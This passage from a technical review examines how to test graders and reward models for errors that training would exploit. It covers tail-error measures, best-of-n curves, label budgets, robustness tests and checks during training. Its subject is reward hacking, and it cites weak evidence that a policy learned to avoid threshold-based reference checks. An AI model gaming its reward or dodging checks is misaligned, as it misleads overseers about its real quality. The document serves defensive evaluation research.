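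Ryu and colleagues knew that errors by the training grader could lead to reward hacking, and they chose their grader using 40 answers from the untrained model. Three frontier models supplied the reference labels for five kinds of judgment. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the highest average Pearson correlation with those labels, at 0.714, followed by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 0.696. On rubric criteria alone, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B scored higher, at 0.735 against 0.719. Differences this small on 40 answers can't reliably separate two graders. Pearson correlation also doesn't distinguish false positives from false negatives on pass/fail criteria. The trained policy did well in later tests, so the choice may have been good, but the correlation couldn't have established that in advance.

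Higher agreement doesn't always lead to a better policy, even when the grader is the same model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-20B grade each criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 grades agreed less often with a panel of stronger models in all four settings. Yet policies trained on them scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, although the differences were at most 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because the 0-to-10 grades produced fewer ties between answers to the same prompt, which gave the policy more differences to learn from.

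## How can a grader be tested for errors that training would exploit?

Developers can look for the rare errors that small random samples miss by measuring a grader's largest overestimates or by checking the outputs it scores highest.

### Measuring large overestimates

Four measures concentrate on these errors. All of them need outputs sampled from the policy.

- The false positive rate among top-scored outputs is the share of, say, the top 1% by grader score that the reference rejects. It needs only pass/fail labels.
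- Tail excess, which Gui and colleagues use, is the average true quality of the top-scored outputs minus the average for all outputs. It needs reference scores, but they can be on a different scale from the grader's.
- The 99th percentile of U − V is the smallest value that at least 99% of errors don't exceed. The grader and reference must share a scale.
- The average of the worst 1% of overestimates is the mean of U − V over the 1% of outputs where it is largest. It also needs a shared scale.

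The three invented graders from the earlier example have these values, with a pass mark of 0:

| Measure | Noisy | Lenient | Rarely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives among the top 1% of scores | Almost 0% | 0% | 45% |
| Tail excess in the top 1% of scores | 2.38 | 2.67 | 0.26 |
| 99th percentile of U − V | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 1% of overestimates | 1.33 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

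The rarely wrong grader matched or beat the noisy one on every ordinary metric, but it did far worse on three of these four measures. The exception is the 99th percentile, which misses an error affecting exactly 1% of answers. The 99.5th percentile would catch it, with a value of 5.

Averaging the worst 1% avoids that problem, but it counts overestimates that rarely affect selection, such as the earlier one that scored an answer worth −3 at only 2. Overrating every answer by the same amount also raises this average, even though it doesn't change which answer wins. For best-of-n, it makes sense to subtract the grader's average error on each prompt before averaging the worst 1%.

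A real judge can also fail on the outputs it scores highest. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) examined the text summaries that GPT-4o scored highest. In two of four comparisons, people rated those summaries below the average of the whole pool. When the study used a held-out human rater's scores instead of GPT-4o's, the top-scored summaries beat the average in all 32 comparisons. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem with a visual reward model for robots, where the model's evaluation hid errors on the cases that optimisation amplified.

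### Drawing the best-of-n curve

A developer who plans to use best-of-n can measure its effect directly by plotting the grader's score and the reference score of the chosen answer as n grows. This doesn't require a new experiment for every n. Given K answers to a prompt, sort them by grader score and let r_j be the reference score of the answer in jth place from the bottom. Gui and colleagues give the exact average for a random subset of n answers:

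average reference score = Σ_j [C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n)] × r_j, for j from n to K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The answer ranked jth from the bottom wins if the subset consists of it and n − 1 of the j − 1 answers below it.

Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest grader score, have reference scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. If we draw n of them at random without replacement and keep the one with the highest grader score, its average reference score is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.50 for n = 2, 0.425 for n = 3 and 0.30 for n = 4. The average grader score of the kept answer rises with n, but its average reference score peaks at n = 2.

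*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) draws such curves from 8,192 answers per prompt. It starts both curves at zero for n = 1 and measures each in its own standard deviations, because the two scores have different scales. Labelling that many answers requires a reference grader, but people can label part of a smaller pool. With 1,000 answers to a prompt and n = 100, the winner has less than a 1% chance of coming from outside the 50 highest-scoring answers, so labelling those 50 is nearly enough.

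Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, reduce the two curves to one number:

capture index = 1 − (gain in reference score) / (gain in grader's score)

If the grader's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the reference score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means true quality fell. The average index in best-of-64 was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs, 0.25 for those trained on 20,000 and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

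### How many random labels does it take?

If a grader badly overrates 1% of outputs, 200 random labels will miss the error completely with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If 300 random labels turn up no such error, the 95% upper limit on its rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

The limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean labels. An error rate of about 1/n can undermine best-of-n, and ruling it out takes about 3n clean labels, or 300 for best-of-100 and 3,000 for best-of-1,000. By the same rule, each of the earlier RLOO runs, which sampled 78,000 answers, would need 234,000 clean labels.

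Finding an error also takes fewer labels than estimating how common it is. If a grader badly overrates 3 of 300 outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

These figures assume that the labeller notices every error. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation of how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more in tests of AI agents. It takes about 3 / (0.05 × 0.8) = 75 if reviewers catch 80% of flaws, and 120 with an AI scanner that catches half.

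### Labelling the highest scores first

Grading takes little compute, so a developer can grade a large sample of outputs and label only those with the highest scores. Suppose 20% of the outputs in the top 1% are badly overrated and the grader makes no such errors elsewhere. Then 0.2% of all outputs are badly overrated. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a developer needs to label about 1,500 outputs chosen at random from the whole sample, but only 14 chosen at random from the top 1%.

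The resulting sample exaggerates the overall error rate, because it contains too many top-scored outputs. Weighting corrects this. Suppose a developer grades 10,000 outputs and labels two random samples:

| Group | Outputs | Labels | Errors found | Outputs each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of scores | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| The rest | 9,900 | 150 | 3 | 66 |

The raw error rate is 13/200, or 6.5%. The weighted estimate is (10 × 2 + 3 × 66) / 10,000, or 2.2%. The weighted estimate is valid only if the developer chooses the outputs at random within each group, and it is imprecise because each error in the lower group counts for 66 outputs. Even if the 150 labels from the lower group had shown no errors, the error rate in that group could have been as high as 2%. Some of those outputs could become a problem if training makes them more common.

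Mohl and colleagues used this method to check AI scanners that look for flaws in agent transcripts. They aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then weighted the results. The estimates were still imprecise where flaws were rare. One scanner caught an estimated 74% of tool failures, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

Letting the grader's confidence decide where human labels are unnecessary is risky. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on systems that answer questions and cite evidence. For one system, the rule cut the labels for the highest-scoring tenth of answers from 25 to 5 because their scores were almost 1, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their evidence. The mean squared error of the system's estimated quality was 72% higher than when the labels were spread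 evenly across score bands.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting by labeling examples from each score band in proportion to its size. On their preference data, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with ignoring the scores. This design works well for estimating an average, but someone looking for overestimates should still add labels among the highest scores. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that supports both even and uneven sampling, with the necessary weights.

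### Which outputs should the test contain?

Outputs from the starting policy are an obvious test set because the grader will score them first, but they can't show how it treats things the policy hasn't yet learned to write. Outputs from later checkpoints can show this, and a short trial run of training against the grader is one way to get them early.

Most public benchmarks use outputs from models other than the policy being trained, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* warns that they often don't cover the outputs that matter. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, reward models trained on other models' outputs improved on validation data of the same kind but didn't improve results on the downstream task. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, however, test answers from the policy itself weren't consistently the best predictor of the outcome.

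The hardest test uses outputs found by searching for high scores. Such a search can reveal an error that random sampling would almost never find, but by itself it doesn't show how often the policy would exploit that error. Developers can estimate this frequency with importance sampling if they know how much the search favoured each output. For example, an output that the search made 1,000 times more likely than it is under the policy gets a weight of 1/1,000.

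Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from small language models better than random sampling. They didn't test graders, and keeping track of the probabilities would be harder in a search over long answers.

### What do robustness tests find?

A robustness test changes something that shouldn't affect the grader's verdict and checks whether the verdict changes. Unlike the measures above, it needs few or no new labels.

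In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and some fell below chance. One small change to mathematics items cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

They also trained an ordinary reward model and a version that learned to give paraphrases similar scores:

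| Category | Original items, ordinary | Original items, robust | Altered items, ordinary | Altered items, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The ordinary model scores higher than the robust one in every category on the original items, but lower in three of four on the altered items. When Wu and colleagues used each model to improve a language model's outputs, the outputs obtained with the robust one won up to 59% of comparisons. This is some evidence that the altered items better predicted which model would improve outputs more, although it comes from one pair of training methods.

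LLM judges are also sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two differently worded instructions. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on identical prompts. A judge's stability can depend on how hard the items are. In Norman and colleagues' study, reversing the order of two answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench items but 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench items. Seven of 16 judges were at least 1.5 times as likely to change their verdict on JudgeBench as on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more stable on JudgeBench.

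Adding a fault to an output tests a grader's accuracy as well as its stability, because the tester already knows the right verdict. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judge Reliability Harness*, editing 16 records of AI agents at work to add a rule violation to each. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, and three other judges each missed two. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edits.

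No judge in that study was reliable on all four benchmarks, but the samples are too small to rank the judges. Most tests used ten items. The lowest score on one test of paraphrases was 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 74%.

### Why the test has to continue during training

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a reward model becomes outdated as the policy trains. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited training data can only give it the best fit to the outputs it learned from. When those outputs came from the starting policy, the fit is typically best only at the policy's first training step. A validation score becomes outdated for the same reason. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more broadly that tests on fixed datasets can't capture how algorithms change their own environment.

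Experiments support the argument. In the first run of one combination Wang and colleagues tested, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The grader hadn't changed, but a growing share of the policy's gain in score didn't reflect real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the exploitation rate rose during training with their weak verifier.

But deterioration isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge calibrated on answers from four other models and then used to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. Throughout training, the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, measured by checking all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. This is encouraging, though the run was short and the answers were checkable.

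A practical routine is to label a fresh random sample and some of the top-scored outputs at regular checkpoints. With 50 labels every 50 steps, a 600-step run needs 600 labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends tracking outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent validation. This advice is sensible, but the survey argues for it without testing it.

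Reference checks can also be used during training. Wang and colleagues replaced the grader's score with the reference score on a random share of answers, and penalized the policy for large overestimates. To keep the expected penalty constant, they used smaller penalties when they checked more often. Checking 20% of answers with small penalties produced a model whose answers beat the starting model's 71.4% of the time, compared with 67.2% for checking 2% with large penalties and 66.6% for no checks. Because the reference had influenced training, they used separate judges to measure the result. A developer who trains with reference checks likewise needs another reference for the final evaluation.

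### Three objections and a weaker result than expected

Estimates of a grader's largest errors are noisy because they depend on few outputs. With 1,000 randomly sampled outputs, the average of the worst 1% of overestimates depends on ten. Mistakes in the reference labels make this worse, because a reference label that is too low makes the grader's score look too high. If the reference labels wrongly reject 2% of outputs and the grader wrongly passes 0.5%, most apparent false positives could be mistakes in the reference. Getting a second, independent label for each apparent error would remove many of these mistakes.

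Statistical models can use a small sample to forecast rarer events, but only roughly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted the worst risk among 10,000 queries from smaller samples. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error on a logarithmic scale from 2.15 to 1.29, but a typical forecast was still wrong by a factor of more than three. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from 30% of its 7,725 queries, but the full set consisted of paraphrases of only 309 originals. Both studies forecast harmful outputs, so their accuracy may not carry over to grading errors.

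More labels also can't reveal mistakes that the reference shares with the grader. Wang and colleagues used two reference reward models that agreed with each other on 91.4% of pairs, but judges from other model families agreed with the combined reference on only 85% to 87%. Those judges make mistakes too, but the gap is a reason to include references from other families and, where possible, answers that people or programs can check.

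Developers and policies can both adapt to a known test. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models' high scores on RewardBench partly reflect overfitting to that benchmark. During training, Wang and colleagues checked every answer on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. They found 3.7% more answers than expected just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% more when checks were random. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 points, so this is only weak evidence that the policy learned to avoid the checks. Random checks and a private, regularly refreshed test set are still sensible precautions.

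Tail measures haven't clearly outperformed ordinary ranking metrics. Gui and colleagues used tail excess on half of their data to predict where limiting n would help on the other half. Tail excess had an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for rank accuracy, and the interval for the difference includes zero. A measure based only on the spread of the grader's scores did worse than chance, at 0.355, so reference labels were essential. Limiting n raised the share of correct picks by 9.2 percentage points in the six combinations of model and task with a negative tail excess, compared with 0.85 points across all 65 combinations. Tail measures may still help show where a grader fails and at what n.

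### Which metrics to report for each use

For a pass rate, rearranging the earlier formula for the share of outputs that a grader passes gives a direct correction:

true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which the grader passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If it passes 60% of all answers, the true share of good answers is (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. Without this correction, the grader overstates the share of good answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same on the new outputs.

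In the table, "experiment" means researchers compared the metric with a relevant outcome, even if only for a few graders. "Argument" means the recommendation follows from mathematics or reasoning that researchers haven't tested with such a comparison.

| Use | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a pass rate | False positive and false negative rates, and the corrected pass rate | Argument |
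| Filtering individual outputs | Precision and recall at the chosen pass mark | Argument |
| Comparing systems | Kendall's tau among systems of similar quality | Experiment |
| Comparing systems | Error rates for each system separately | Argument |
| Picking the best of n answers | Recovery and tie rate on similar answers | Experiment |
| Picking the best of n answers | Best-of-n curve up to the intended n | Experiment |
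| Picking the best of n answers | Tail excess or false positives among the top scores | Experiment for tail excess, with no clear advantage over rank accuracy; argument for false positives |
| Choosing a grader for training | Pairwise accuracy on several varied answers per prompt | Experiment, with mixed results |
| Choosing a grader for training | Reward variance on the policy's own outputs | Experiment, with six graders |
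| Choosing a grader for training | False positives separately from false negatives | Experiment, but the difference may depend on whether errors follow a pattern |
| Choosing a grader for training | Average of the worst 1% of overestimates | Argument |
| Monitoring training | Reference score alongside the grader's score at regular checkpoints | Experiment |
| Monitoring training | Fresh labels for the top-scored outputs | Argument |
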